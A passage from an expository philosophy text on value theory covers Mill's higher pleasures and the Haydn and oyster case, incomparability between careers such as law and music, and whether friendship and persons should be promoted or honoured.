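A defender might also say that some neighbours in the series are incomparable, so that there is no exact point at which enough of the lesser good becomes better. This makes the break less sharp but does not remove it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a version of their theorem that allows for incomparable goods. If no amount of the last good in the series is better than a certain amount of the first, then the same is true of at least one pair of neighbours.

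Spectrum arguments can also go wrong if the series has no fixed number of steps. Suppose quality starts at 10, and each step covers half the remaining distance to 5. Each life is followed by a slightly worse one, but no number of steps takes quality down to 5, let alone to an oyster's 1. So even if we can always compensate for a small enough loss of quality, it does not follow that we can reach the oyster. Broome calls this the "continuum fallacy" and finds it in several published spectrum arguments, including one of Parfit's. The theorem avoids this objection because it concerns a finite series that does reach the oyster.

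### Why addition makes the break sharper

Griffin thought that some values could stay constant as they accumulated and still never add up to a greater one, and he did not want to explain superiority by diminishing value. He also thought superiority was usually weak, so that a large amount of the lesser good could outweigh a small amount of the greater. Jensen (2008), in *Millian Superiorities and the Repugnant Conclusion*, showed that weak superiority is incompatible with constant value.

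Adding values up requires a condition called *independence*. Under this condition, one thing is at least as good as another if and only if replacing the second with the first in any larger whole gives a whole at least as good as the original. Jensen proved that, under independence, weak superiority implies strong superiority.

Suppose, for example, that Haydn's whole life is better than any number of oyster-years, but nine oyster-years are at least as good as half of his life. If we swap one half for nine oyster-years, then by independence the result is at least as good as the whole life. If we swap the other half for nine more, the result is again at least as good. So eighteen oyster-years are at least as good as Haydn's whole life, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same reasoning works for any numbers. If *k* units of the lesser good are at least as good as one unit of the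 greater, then *mk* units are at least as good as *m* units of the greater.

The formula with a ceiling avoids this only by violating independence. If we add the value of Haydn's part of a life to the value of the oyster's part, the first swap raises the total slightly, from 12 to 12.13. The second swap replaces a half-life worth 6 with nine more oyster-years, which add only 2.37 because the first nine already provide most of the value that oyster-years can have.

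Susumu Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, noticed that the proof needs only half of the condition: that replacing a part with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. Assuming only this also makes the spectrum harder to accept, because if the first good in a finite series is even weakly superior to the last, then some good in the series is *strongly* superior to the next, so a single unit of it is better than any number of units of the next, which is only slightly worse.

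A maximiser who adds values up therefore cannot say that enough of Haydn's life outweighs any amount of oyster pleasure but a little of it does not. She has to accept either that a long enough oyster life is better than Haydn's, or that even the smallest part of Haydn's life is better than an eternity as an oyster. In the second case, as Jensen notes, no real number could express how many times better it is.

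Crisp's own preferences illustrate how someone might reject independence. He would choose reading all of Jane Austen over any amount of a mildly pleasant massage, but he thinks it reasonable to give up *Northanger Abbey* for a huge and varied supply of lower pleasures. If a reader could make that exchange for each of Austen's six novels, whatever else her life contained, six exchanges would leave her with no Austen and a life at least as good as before. So Crisp has to say that the importance of a novel depends on what remains. That is believable, since she loses Austen altogether only when she gives up the last novel. This reason for rejecting independence does not require the lower pleasures to grow stale.

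### A small chance of Haydn's life

Strong superiority has a surprising consequence under risk if a small chance of a good counts as a small amount of it. Suppose the angel offers you a choice between a trillion years as an oyster for certain and a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of Haydn's life and otherwise no life at all. We can describe each option by its expected number of Haydn lives and its expected number of oyster-years.

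- The ticket is (0.000000001, 0).
- The oyster's life is (0, 1,000,000,000,000).

Someone who ranks Haydn's good strictly above the oyster's compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break a tie. Philosophers call this ranking *lexical* because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next. She takes the ticket, and would still take it if the chance were a billion times smaller or the oyster lived a billion times longer.

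Giving Haydn's life infinite value leads to the same choice but creates a further problem. If a gamble's value is the probability of the prize multiplied by the prize's value, any chance of an infinitely valuable prize is infinitely valuable, so a one-in-a-billion chance of Haydn's life would be as good as a certainty. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that a lexical ranking avoids this result, since a higher chance of the higher good is still better.

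Neither consequence follows if value is bounded. If the figures of 12 for Haydn and just under 10 for the longest oyster lives are also the right weights for gambles, the ticket is worth 0.000000012. The oyster's life contains more value than that within its first half-second. A chance of Haydn's life is better than every oyster life only if the chance is at least ten in twelve, or about 83 per cent.

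So two people who would both choose Haydn's life over any oyster life can disagree about the ticket. Their choices between gambles can show whether they think the two lives differ in kind or think the oyster life's value has a ceiling, which their choices without risk do not show. Anyone who would refuse the ticket does not hold a lexical ranking, even if she would choose Haydn's life over an oyster life of any length.

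A lexical ranking is demanding even without gambles. Crisp observes that if reading philosophy is lexically better than drinking gin and tonic, a person should keep reading for as long as she can properly enjoy it, and have a drink only when she is too tired to go on. He thinks this austere life would be a mistake. Mill sometimes writes of comparing whole "modes of existence", and Crisp suggests applying the idea of superiority to whole lives instead of single pleasures, because it is more plausible there.

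### Whether the judges can settle it

A utilitarian who counts only the quantity of pleasure can explain much of what Mill's judges prefer. Haydn's pleasures are much more intense than the oyster's, and he has more of them at once. At the thousand-to-one ratio assumed earlier, his life is better than 50,000 years as an oyster, and no real person has ever had to consider a longer oyster life than that.

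Mill's wording also allows this explanation. His judges refuse any quantity of the lower pleasure of which *their nature is capable*, and human nature is capable of only so much. A life of eighty years contains about 700,000 hours. If an hour of great music were worth a million hours in a warm bath, competent judges would refuse to trade it for all the bathing they could ever have, as Mill describes, even though two million hours of bathing would be worth more. Their refusal therefore doesn't show whether some larger amount of bathing would outweigh the music or no amount would.

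Some readers think Mill needed only a rate of exchange between higher and lower pleasures. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, argues that quality and quantity trade off against each other, as they do when people buy wine, and that higher pleasures do not lexically dominate lower ones. Saunders believes Mill can still answer the case of Haydn and the oyster. But Mill could not do so with a fixed rate of exchange. If Haydn's life is a million times as good as a year of the oyster's life, the angel can outweigh it by offering the oyster slightly more than a million years.

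Another question is who could judge. Alan Ryan, whom Crisp quotes, doubts that a philosopher who is half-hearted about sensual pleasure can estimate the attractions of debauchery. And nobody has lived as both a composer and an oyster. Crisp replies that many philosophers he knows enjoy bodily pleasures, and that humans eat, sleep and play, so they know more about a pig's life than a pig knows about a human's. This experience helps them judge what an animal's pleasures are like, but no human has had those pleasures for a million years.

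The quantitative utilitarian can also question whether anyone's intuitions about such lengths are reliable. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) argues for the parallel conclusion about populations, that for any number of happy lives, some larger number of lives barely worth living would be better. It contends that opposition to this conclusion rests on an intuition that several factors may distort. People can make similar mistakes about the oyster. Someone trying to imagine a billion years of floating probably imagines a few dull afternoons, and adds a boredom that the oyster doesn't feel. Few people react differently to a million years and a billion, although a billion is a thousand times as long.

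This last observation is consistent with both views. People who cannot grasp large numbers would react the same way to a million years and a billion, but so would people who rightly thought the number made no difference. The spectrum argument has the same problem. If each of a hundred steps doubles the length of the life, the last life is about 10³⁰ times as long as the first, and we cannot grasp that number any better.

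Kraut defends the intuition by appealing to experience. He says he knows what a mildly pleasant taste is like and can judge, without further explanation, that no amount of it would equal the best of human life. He compares a student who writes many C papers with one who writes fewer A papers, and says that no number of C papers would make the first student better. But we judge students by the quality of their work, not the number of papers, so twenty A papers don't make a better student than ten either. A maximiser will say that pleasant years are different, because twenty are better than ten.

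### Whether Mill can remain a hedonist

Mill says that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends. Critics have long argued that this conflicts with his distinction between higher and lower pleasures. *Mill's Higher Pleasures and the Choice of Character* (1992) sets out the dilemma. If higher pleasures are better because they contain more pleasure, the distinction is unnecessary. If they are better for some other reason, Mill has compromised his hedonism.

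Crisp thinks Mill has an answer. Beaumont's *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence* describes the usual reading, on which the quantity of a pleasure is its intensity multiplied by its duration, and Mill denies that value is proportional to quantity. Mill can then say that how pleasurable an experience is depends on its nature as well as its intensity and duration. Nobility, for example, makes an enjoyable experience more pleasurable, but a noble experience that nobody enjoys is worth nothing. Similarly, four minutes of a pleasure are better than two, but lasting four minutes is not good in itself. If a critic asks why the nature of a pleasure should matter, Mill can reply that explanations end somewhere, and that Bentham cannot explain why intensity matters either.

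On this interpretation, Mill can still tell people to seek as much pleasure as possible, because quality helps determine how much pleasure there is. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz contrast it with the view that quality affects only the *value* of a pleasure. Anyone who holds that view must give up the principle that more pleasure is always better, and with it the usual sense of "the greatest happiness".

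Mill therefore has a consistent position, but he needs a different account of pleasure from Bentham's, and he never gives one. Bentham thought of pleasure as a feeling that all pleasant experiences share and that varies only in intensity and length. On this view, the nobility of an experience cannot change the amount of pleasure in it.

Crisp also asks why nobility should improve a life only by way of enjoyment. He describes a morose naturalist who catalogues the plants and animals of an unexplored part of Africa without enjoying the work. Crisp thinks the achievement makes the man's life better for him, and so rejects hedonism. Scarre, in *Utilitarianism*, sees a similar problem for hedonism in Mill's claim that people become happy by developing an excellent character. People value cream buns because eating them brings happiness, but excellence seems able to make people happy only because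 they already value it, which suggests that it is worth having for its own sake.

Kraut keeps Mill's interest in experience but rejects the idea that pleasure is its only valuable part. He imagines a concertgoer who has read about an orchestra's unique sound and is looking forward to hearing it. She would be deeply disappointed to get the pleasure of the concert without the sound. Kraut thinks the sound, the thoughts and the emotions are all part of what makes the evening good, and they need not be amounts of any one thing.

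A strict hedonist could accept that some pleasures are superior to others without appealing to quality. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest treating moments of intense pleasure and moments of faint pleasure as different kinds of good, and letting the value of the faint ones level off as they accumulate. A life of intense pleasure could then be better than any length of oyster life. But Mill wanted to divide pleasures by their nature, not their strength. Dividing them by strength would make a quiet hour with a poem a lower pleasure and the thrill of winning at push-pin a higher one.

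## Lawyer or clarinettist: choosing between careers with no common scale

Most people can say whether Haydn's life is better than the oyster's, even if they disagree about why, but some options cannot be ranked. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that neither career seems better than the other, and that Raz argues they are not equally good either. If he is right, there is no best career for that person to choose.

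Philosophers call such options "incommensurable", but use the word in more than one way. Some mean only that two goods have no common unit, so we may know that one is better but not by how much. Raz makes the stronger claim that the careers are incomparable.

### A pay rise of £10

The *small-improvement argument* is meant to show that the two careers are not equally good. Suppose the law firm offers another £10 a year.

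1. Neither the legal career nor the musical career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with the extra £10 is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with the extra £10 is still not better than the musical career.
4. So the original careers were not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. If two planks have the same length, a plank a millimetre longer than one of them is longer than both. So if the two careers were equally good, an extra £10 for either one would settle the choice, but few people torn between law and music would find that £10 settled it.

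The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that a large enough salary increase can make one of two such careers better. The argument therefore suggests that there is a range of legal salaries over which neither career is better, and that a £10 rise usually leaves the salary within that range. It does not show that money is irrelevant to the choice, or that music is superior to pay in the way that Haydn's life may be superior to any amount of oyster pleasure.

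The argument is also better evidence of incomparability than the feeling of being torn. James Griffin pointed out that people can miss what they give up even when they know which option they prefer. Someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate may still be sorry to go without the chocolate. She regrets the loss because vanilla does not replace chocolate, even though she can compare the two.

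### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

Raz accepts the argument. There are good reasons for each career, but they do not make one better than the other or the two equally good. Either choice is therefore justified, and the person chooses by an act of will.

In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Chang argues that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal, because they can be *on a par*. She thinks the argument overlooks this possibility. Her main example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to have been exactly equal, but it seems wrong to say that we cannot compare them at all.

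To support this, Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that if two very different things are comparable, a small difference of one kind cannot make them incomparable. So Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up to Michelangelo.

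A famous bad argument concludes that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed, because removing one grain never seems to make the difference. Chang's critics, including Luke Elson, have asked whether her argument makes the same mistake. If comparability fades gradually along the line, each step can look harmless even though the conclusion is false.

A preference-based account can allow for parity without adding anything mysterious. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that one thing is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and that two things are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either. If law and music are on a par, someone who prefers law and someone who prefers music can both be reasonable, and each can choose the career she prefers.

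John Broome offers a third explanation, vagueness. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and for others there is no definite answer, even if we count their hairs. Broome thinks "better" works the same way. It may be indeterminate whether law is better than music. If so, the claim that law is better is not false, contrary to what Raz and Chang believe.

| Explanation | Is law better than music? | How the careers compare |
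|---|---|---|
| Incomparability (Raz) | No | They do not |
| Parity (Chang) | No | They are on a par |
| Vagueness (Broome) | No definite answer | One is better or they are equal, but it is indeterminate which |

Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. As the lawyer's pay rises from almost nothing to a fortune, music is better at first and law is better at the end. If Raz is right, there is a range in between where neither is better, but surely no exact pound marks its upper edge. Near that edge, music is definitely not better, and it is vague whether law is. Broome relies on the principle that if A is not better than B, and it is not definitely false that B is better than A, then B is better than A. It follows that law is better near the edge, so the edge is not vague. Broome thinks the vagueness is undeniable, so he rejects the range of incomparability.

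The principle has counterexamples. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) describe a bronze statue to which someone is soldering a bronze crown. Suppose the statue weighed 100 kg before the soldering began, the crown weighs 5 kg, and it is now vague whether the crown is part of the statue. The statue is definitely not lighter than 100 kg, and it is not definitely false that it is heavier, so the principle implies that it is heavier. The same reasoning implies that it is lighter than 105 kg. The statue would then have to include some of the crown but not all of it, which nobody believes.

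Vagueness could still explain the careers example even if Broome's principle is false. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument in its title fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy. People who agree that the better-paid legal career is "still not better" than music may mean only that it is not *clearly* better, and likewise for the claim that neither original career is better. If so, the careers could be equal, or one could be slightly better, without anyone being able to say so.

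### Choosing without a best option

Sen's distinction between an optimal option (at least as good as every other) and a maximal one (bettered by none) shows how much of maximising can survive if Raz is right. Suppose a graduate has three offers:

- **Law**, at £80,000 a year.
- **Poorer law**, the same job at £70,000.
- **Music**, a post in an orchestra.

Law is better than poorer law. Music is incomparable with both.

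| Offer | Is any other offer better? | Is it at least as good as both others? |
|---|---|---|
| Law | No | No, because it is not at least as good as music |
| Poorer law | Yes, law | No |
| Music | No | No, because it is not at least as good as either legal job |

Law and music are maximal, poorer law is not, and none of the three is optimal. A graduate who insists on an optimal option therefore cannot choose. If she is content with a maximal option, she can take either law or music. She can reject poorer law by comparing the options' value, but she cannot decide between law and music that way.

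Chang thinks that only a fact about how the options compare can justify a choice, and that the absence of a better option is not such a fact. On her view, no choice between law and music could be objectively rational if they were incomparable, but the graduate may choose either if they are on a par.

Chang's parity and Raz's incomparability differ little in practice. Boot objects in *Parity, Incomparability and Rationally Justified Choice* (2009) that reason can't settle the choice in either case. Chang can say that the graduate has compared the two careers and found them on a par, but the graduate still has to pick one.

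Vagueness gives a different result. If one career is better or the two are equal, at least one is optimal. But if it is indeterminate how they compare, it may also be indeterminate which choice is justified. The graduate then has a best option but cannot identify it.

### Permitted steps to a worse job

Allowing any maximal choice can leave someone worse off when choices come one after another. Suppose the graduate first accepts the £80,000 law job. The orchestra then offers her a post, and since music is not worse than law, she may switch. A year later the £80,000 job has gone, but the firm offers her the one at £70,000. This is not worse than music, so she may switch again. Two permissible switches have taken her from the better-paid law job to the worse-paid one, which she would have rejected at the start. If the firm later offers to restore her old salary for £100, it seems reasonable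 for her to pay, and she can then repeat the same switches.

Defenders of incomparability reply that success in law or music takes years of commitment, so someone who keeps switching careers succeeds in neither. That is true, but the puzzle could also arise with two holidays or two paintings.

Broome's more general answer is that when the graduate chose music over law, she in effect also chose it over any worse legal job. If a worse legal job comes up later, she has already decided against it. She may change her mind without being irrational, as long as she disowns her earlier choice, even though she ends up worse off than she could have been. Her position is puzzling only if she endorses both choices at once. Chang's answer is that people can create reasons by committing themselves. Once the graduate has committed herself to music, she has a new reason to stay with it.

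Both answers change what it means to maximise. What the graduate should do at each point depends on what she has already chosen as well as on the value of her options.

In a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare, a coin toss will decide the graduate's career, and she makes only one choice, between two arrangements.

| Arrangement | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| With a bonus | Law and £100 | Music and £100 |
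| Without a bonus | Music | Law |

Both arrangements give her an even chance of law and an even chance of music, and one adds £100 either way. Hare concludes that she should take the money. But if the coin lands heads, the arrangement with the bonus gives her law and £100 where the other gives her music, and law with £100 is not better than music. If it lands tails, she gets music and £100 instead of law, which is not better either. So the arrangement with the bonus seems better overall, although its outcome is not better on either heads or tails. Philosophers still disagree about whether she has any reason to prefer it.

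### Whether incomparability can defeat maximising

These puzzles are a problem for anyone who uses incomparability to argue against maximising, though they do not show that incomparability is impossible. Bailey (1998), in *Is it Rational to Maximize?*, defends utilitarianism against the charge that maximising is incoherent because goods are plural and incommensurable. He argues that any incommensurability strong enough to make maximising incoherent leads to "an intolerable paradox", and that critics have misunderstood what maximising requires.

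The two careers show why a critic of maximising might have to claim too much. If only some pairs of options are incomparable, the graduate can still reject any option that is worse than another, so the weaker kind of maximising is still possible. To rule that out too, the critic would have to claim that almost all options are incomparable. She might say, for example, that no gain in one good ever makes up for a loss in another. But then a job with ten times the pay and one minute less music a year would not be better than the alternative. Almost any real choice involves some small loss, so hardly any choice could be a mistake.

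By contrast, the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell argued in 2001 that an agent with a complex aim cannot rationally pursue it only by promoting it. A clarinettist, for example, might aim for a life that combines music, friendship and honesty. To promote this aim as a whole, she needs to know which of two lives achieves more of it, and there may be no answer if one contains better music and the other closer friendships. She also has to decide how to act on each part of her aim. She might practise in order to play better, but refuse to lie to get an audition, even if the lie would give her more opportunities to be honest later.

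A maximiser can partly answer this. Even without a complete ranking, the clarinettist can see that some lives are worse than others on every count, and promoting her aim at least means avoiding those. But she needs some other way to choose from the rest. So Bailey's claim that incomparability does not make maximising incoherent is compatible with Chappell's claim that a person with several aims needs to do more than maximise.

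### The case for comparability

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that incomparability conflicts with how comparative words such as "better", "funnier" and "healthier" work. On their view, if two things can each be more or less good in the same sense, either one is better or they are equally good. They do not claim that everything is comparable in every respect. The Eiffel Tower, for example, is neither taller nor shorter than the square root of two, since a number has no height.

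Their simplest evidence against incomparability is an inference such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's." This sounds valid. But if the papers were incomparable, it would be true that Taylor's isn't as good as Kyle's and false that Kyle's is better. Anyone who believes in incomparability therefore has to explain why the inference sounds valid.

A more elaborate argument uses a principle called *Strong Monotonicity*, which is that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Suppose a series of musical careers differs only in pay, which falls by £10 at each step. The career at the top is good, and the one at the bottom pays so little that it is not. Somewhere in the series, a good career comes immediately before one that is not good.

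If the small-improvement argument works in general, some legal career is incomparable with both of these neighbouring musical careers. If that legal career is good, then by the principle it is better than the musical career that is not good. If the legal career is not good, then the good musical career is better than it. Either way, the legal career is comparable with at least one of the two musical careers.

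A believer in incomparability could say that the argument from small improvements fails only at this point in the series. But the same problem comes up at the boundary between careers that are very good and those that are not, and again for "extremely good". It would be strange if incomparability disappeared at each of these boundaries.

The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Johan Gustafsson does so for "good", because the principle conflicts with incomparability. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) also replies to the arguments based on the principle and defends the possibility of incomparability. A critic might say the principle seems true only because we think of clear cases, and that it can fail near the boundary. Dorr and his co-authors answer that the general statement "any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't healthy" sounds just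 as obvious, even though it also covers cases near the boundary.

They attribute the appeal of the small-improvement argument to vagueness. People sometimes say that a man is not bald but not *not* bald either, and they mean only that he is a borderline case. "Neither career is better, and they aren't equal" may also just describe a borderline case. They also point out that the argument proves too much. "Equally good" often means only roughly equal, so if the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be silly to object that one extra term of teaching would not have put either candidate ahead.

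This view implies that one precise weighting of pay against music is correct, or at least that some precise ranking of the careers is true, although nobody could find out what it is. Dorr and colleagues' view of vagueness also implies that a single cent can separate a good career from one that is not good, and they think the first implication is no harder to believe than the second. Many people find both hard to believe. In a companion paper, they derive further controversial conclusions from comparability and acknowledge that opponents may treat these as reasons to reject it.

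In this dispute, the ordinary inferences sound right but conflict with the sense that £10 could not decide between two such different lives. The inferences are strong evidence about how we use the word "better", but weaker evidence that careers have a complete order, because the way we speak can lead us to assume an order that does not exist. A critic who says this must still explain why the assumption is so natural.

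### Combining pay with artistry

Even if one career must be better than the other or the two must be equally good, something has to determine which of these is true. A career is good in several respects, and these may not allow the same kind of measurement. We can measure pay on a ratio scale, but perhaps we can only put careers in order of artistry.

Adding the scores does not work. Suppose law scores 100 for pay (in thousands of pounds) and 1 for artistry, while music scores 40 and 3. The totals are 101 for law and 43 for music. But if artistry is only ordinal, we could just as well give music 90 for artistry instead of 3. Music's total would then be 130, higher than law's, although neither career has changed.

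Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya which suggests that the problem is not just with addition. Suppose a rule must rank the options completely, whatever their scores in each respect. Suppose it must also meet these conditions:

- Options that tie in every respect tie overall.
- How two options compare depends only on their own scores.
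- An option that is better in every respect is better overall.
- A sufficiently tiny change in the scores never overturns a definite ranking.
- The ranking stays the same when we change the numbers in any way that the scales allow.

By the theorem, if the respects fall into groups that can't be compared with each other, any such rule uses only one group and ignores the rest, even when that group yields a tie. If pay and artistry are the only two respects, the better career is either always the better-paid one or always the more artistic one.

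One response is to give up complete rankings, as Raz does. Another is to drop the condition about tiny changes, which allows a rule that ranks careers by artistry and uses pay only to break ties. Hedden and Nebel find such rules too extreme for most purposes, because the slightest gain in artistry would outweigh any loss of pay.

They prefer to reject the condition about changing the numbers. Dividing every number for pay by four can reflect either a new unit or a real pay cut, and Nebel's doubled numbers for well-being are ambiguous in the same way. The standard framework cannot distinguish the two cases, so if switching from pounds to pence makes no difference to which career is better, as seems right, then a pay cut must make no difference either.

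Someone might reasonably think that a career in music at £40,000 is better than one in law at £100,000. If both salaries fell to a quarter, music would pay £10,000 and law £25,000. She might then think law is better, because she could not live on what the orchestra paid. Ignoring the pay cut is therefore a mistake, even though the cut changes neither the ratio between the salaries nor the order of the careers by artistry.

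Hedden and Nebel therefore propose treating degrees as basic, as Nebel does for well-being, and ranking careers by their actual salaries instead of by numbers alone. If a rule can respond to real changes in pay, the theorem no longer implies that it must ignore either pay or artistry.

This removes a proof that no sensible combination is possible, but it does not identify a sensible combination. Many rules now meet the remaining conditions, and they weigh pay against artistry differently. Hedden and Nebel defend none of these rules, and allow that it may be indeterminate which one goes with a given concept. If two equally acceptable rules for "a good career" disagree about law and music, the graduate is again in the position Broome describes.

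## Friendship: goods that are valued without being multiplied

The graduate had trouble choosing between law and music because they offer different goods. Maximising looks easier when everything at stake is the same good and can be counted. Suppose Nadia, who thinks friendship is one of the best things there is, knows a humiliating secret about her friend Tom. If she tells it as a funny story at dinner, two pairs of strangers at the table will start talking and become friends for life, but Tom will hear about it and never speak to her again. She works out that the world will lose one friendship and gain two, so she tells the story.

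Many people would say that Nadia's arithmetic is right but she has misunderstood friendship. In *Value and Friendship*, Hurka (2006) quotes T. M. Scanlon, who denies that a man shows how much he values friendship by betraying a friend to make several new ones, or to give other people more friends. A friend owes loyalty to a particular person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost every account of friendship requires friends to care about each other for the other's own sake. Nadia treated Tom's friendship as one unit of something the world could have more of without him. She promoted friendship without honouring it, like someone who breaks a promise so that two strangers will keep theirs.

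### Smith's visit to the hospital

The motive behind an act can matter as much to a friend as the act. Stocker (2008), in *La schizophrénie des théories éthiques contemporaines*, the French translation of a 1976 article, describes a bored patient recovering from a long illness. Smith has crossed town to visit him again, and the patient thanks him for being such a good friend. Smith protests that he always tries to do his duty, or whatever he thinks is best. The patient takes this for modesty at first, but as they talk, he realises that Smith means it literally. Smith came because it was his duty, or perhaps because he knew nobody who needed cheering up more and would be easier to cheer up.

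Stocker thinks Smith's visit lacks something that is also missing whenever people take their motives from modern ethical theories. A hedonist may believe that love is among the greatest sources of pleasure. But if she does everything for her partner for the sake of pleasure, she does not love him, and so does not get the pleasures of love. She can have them only by keeping her theory out of her motives. Stocker calls this split between reasons and motives "moral schizophrenia".

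The patient is still replaceable if Smith visits for the sake of some good other than pleasure. If his aim is the good in general, he might as well go skiing when that would produce more good. If his aim is the good of friendship, anyone who offered the same amount of friendship would do as well as the patient.

The hospital case is at least as awkward for people who believe in duty as for maximisers, because Smith may never have maximised anything. Stocker also accepts that many worthwhile acts, such as feeding the sick, can go well whatever the motive. So the case supports the claim that friendship requires certain motives, but it does not show that Nadia acted wrongly, which would require a theory of what it is to value something.

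### Anderson, Scanlon and Cohen on valuing

Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that goods differ in kind because people properly value them in different ways. We *use* a banknote, *appreciate* a painting, *respect* a stranger and *love* a friend. Each way of valuing has its own standards for what to feel, what to notice and how to act. Use suits trading, because someone who values a thing only for its use loses nothing by swapping it for another that works as well. On Anderson's expressive theory, an act is rational if it adequately expresses the attitudes that it makes sense to have towards the people and things involved. The theory also holds that states of affairs, such as the existence of many friendships, usually matter only because people matter.

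By this standard, Nadia valued Tom in a way that suits banknotes. Anderson can explain why the mistake seems to be one of kind, and why a better exchange rate would not have corrected it. Her theory helps less when two friends need Nadia on the same evening, because love is the right attitude to both and Nadia still has to decide which of them to visit.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues that to value something is to think one has reasons to treat it in certain ways, and that only some of these are reasons to bring about more of it. He accepts that our only reasons concerning pleasure may be to promote it. As Hurka reports the view, someone who values friendship has some reason to make new friends and even to encourage friendships between other people. But her main reasons are to be loyal to the friends she has, look after their interests, stay in touch and spend time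 with them. These reasons take priority when they conflict with promoting friendship.

Hurka sees a problem with how Scanlon derives friends' reasons. If Tom is in pain, a good friend mainly wants the pain to stop. Someone who helps him chiefly because she values friendship resembles Smith, who is at the bedside out of duty. Hurka therefore thinks that concern for Tom comes first and that valuing the friendship depends on it. Purdy (2023) argues instead that a person who follows Scanlon's moral theory may be unable to be a good friend, because the theory gives priority to moral reasons.

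In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen defends a bias in favour of existing valuable things. He distinguishes valuing a particular valuable thing from valuing the value in it. A curator who cared only about the amount of beauty in her museum would let a statue be melted down whenever the bronze could make a slightly more beautiful one. Cohen thinks she would have a reason to keep the statue, though a large enough improvement could outweigh that reason. He also describes personal attachments. For example, he would not want to exchange his old pencil eraser even for a perfect copy.

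The same question arises about people, namely whether a person may "trade up", as *Friendship* (2005) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, when someone new comes along. Stocker thinks a man who keeps checking whether another relationship would be better than his present one has already gone wrong. Cohen can explain why, since a slightly better partner would make up for the lost value but would not replace the person.

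A change to the dinner party example separates Cohen's view from Scanlon's. Suppose the two pairs of strangers are already friends, but have quarrelled and will part for ever unless Nadia's story makes them laugh. All three friendships now exist, so a bias towards existing things gives Nadia a reason to save the other two as well as a reason to keep her own, and no longer favours Tom by itself. Nadia's own relationship with Tom still favours him, and Cohen would put this under personal attachment and Scanlon under loyalty.

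### Persons beyond comparison

Immanuel Kant went further and held that the value of persons does not allow comparison at all. In his view, things have a price, so something else can replace them, whereas persons have *dignity*, which he placed "infinitely far above all price". This claim is stronger than Raz's about the two careers, because a big enough pay rise can make one career better than the other.

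Walden (2023), in *Great Beyond All Comparison*, reconstructs an argument that Kant may have had in mind:

1. Persons have infinite value.
2. Infinite sizes cannot be compared with other sizes.
3. So the value of persons is incomparable.

Walden supports the first premise with two principles. The first is that no thing is worth more than a person. Things have value only because people want, use or care about them, and nothing is worth more than whatever gives it its value. A muffin, for instance, is not worth more than the pleasure and nutrition it provides. The second is that for any finite value, there could be a thing worth more. A serum that cures one plague would be worth more if it cured two, and more again if there were a dozen doses. If a person were worth some finite amount, such as a million units, there could be a thing worth two million, which the first principle rules out.

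For the second premise, Walden draws on old puzzles about infinity. There seem to be more whole numbers than square numbers, because most whole numbers are not squares. But we can pair each whole number with its square, with none left over, so there seem to be equally many. Galileo concluded that "more" and "equal" do not apply to infinite collections.

Most mathematicians now disagree. Following Georg Cantor, they say that two collections are the same size if their members can be paired off. By this definition, the whole numbers and the squares are equal in size, and some infinite collections are larger than others. Two people could then each have the smallest infinite value, and we could compare their values and find them equal, but an aristocrat could also claim to have a larger infinite value than other people.

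Walden's reply keeps Cantor's mathematics and extends the principle about things. If people loved a game whose answers are collections, and valued larger answers more, then for every infinite size there could be a thing worth more than that size. Since no thing is worth more than a person, the value of a person cannot be any of these sizes. It would be like the totality of all sets, which cannot have a size without contradiction.

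Walden assumes that the enthusiasm of this game's players makes the answers as valuable as the players take them to be. Someone who doubts this can say that even the most prized answer has limited value. If the value of things has a ceiling, the argument does not reach infinite value. The principle about persons also seems to make the kind of comparison that the conclusion forbids. Walden could answer that we can deny that any thing is worth more than a person without assigning persons an amount of value.

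The argument may also have implications that are hard to accept. If a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or five, most people think there is strong reason to rescue the five, and an obvious explanation is that five people matter more than one. Walden acknowledges that ethics will have no answer in many cases if it settles conflicts between duties by comparing the value of the people involved, but leaves open how much of ethics works this way.

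David Velleman's version, which Walden describes, avoids the mathematics. Velleman thinks we *can* compare people but should not, because the proper way to appreciate a person is to consider her alone. This fits Nadia's case better, because she was right that two is more than one, and her mistake was treating Tom as something to be counted.

Consequentialists can also claim to respect persons. Peter Railton, in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), doubts that an appeal to respect can settle the matter. Kant's followers take respect to mean not using people in certain ways, while a consequentialist takes it to mean that everyone's good has an equal claim on us, including that of the four strangers at dinner, who are persons as much as Tom is.

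### Pettit's case for promoting

Philip Pettit is the best-known defender of promoting over honouring. His *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited* presents consequentialism as a generalisation of utilitarianism that allows for values other than happiness. An earlier essay, *Consequentialism* (1991), gives the example of someone who decides that understanding the history of the universe matters most. She could study it herself, or she could campaign for better teaching, even if that left her little time to read.

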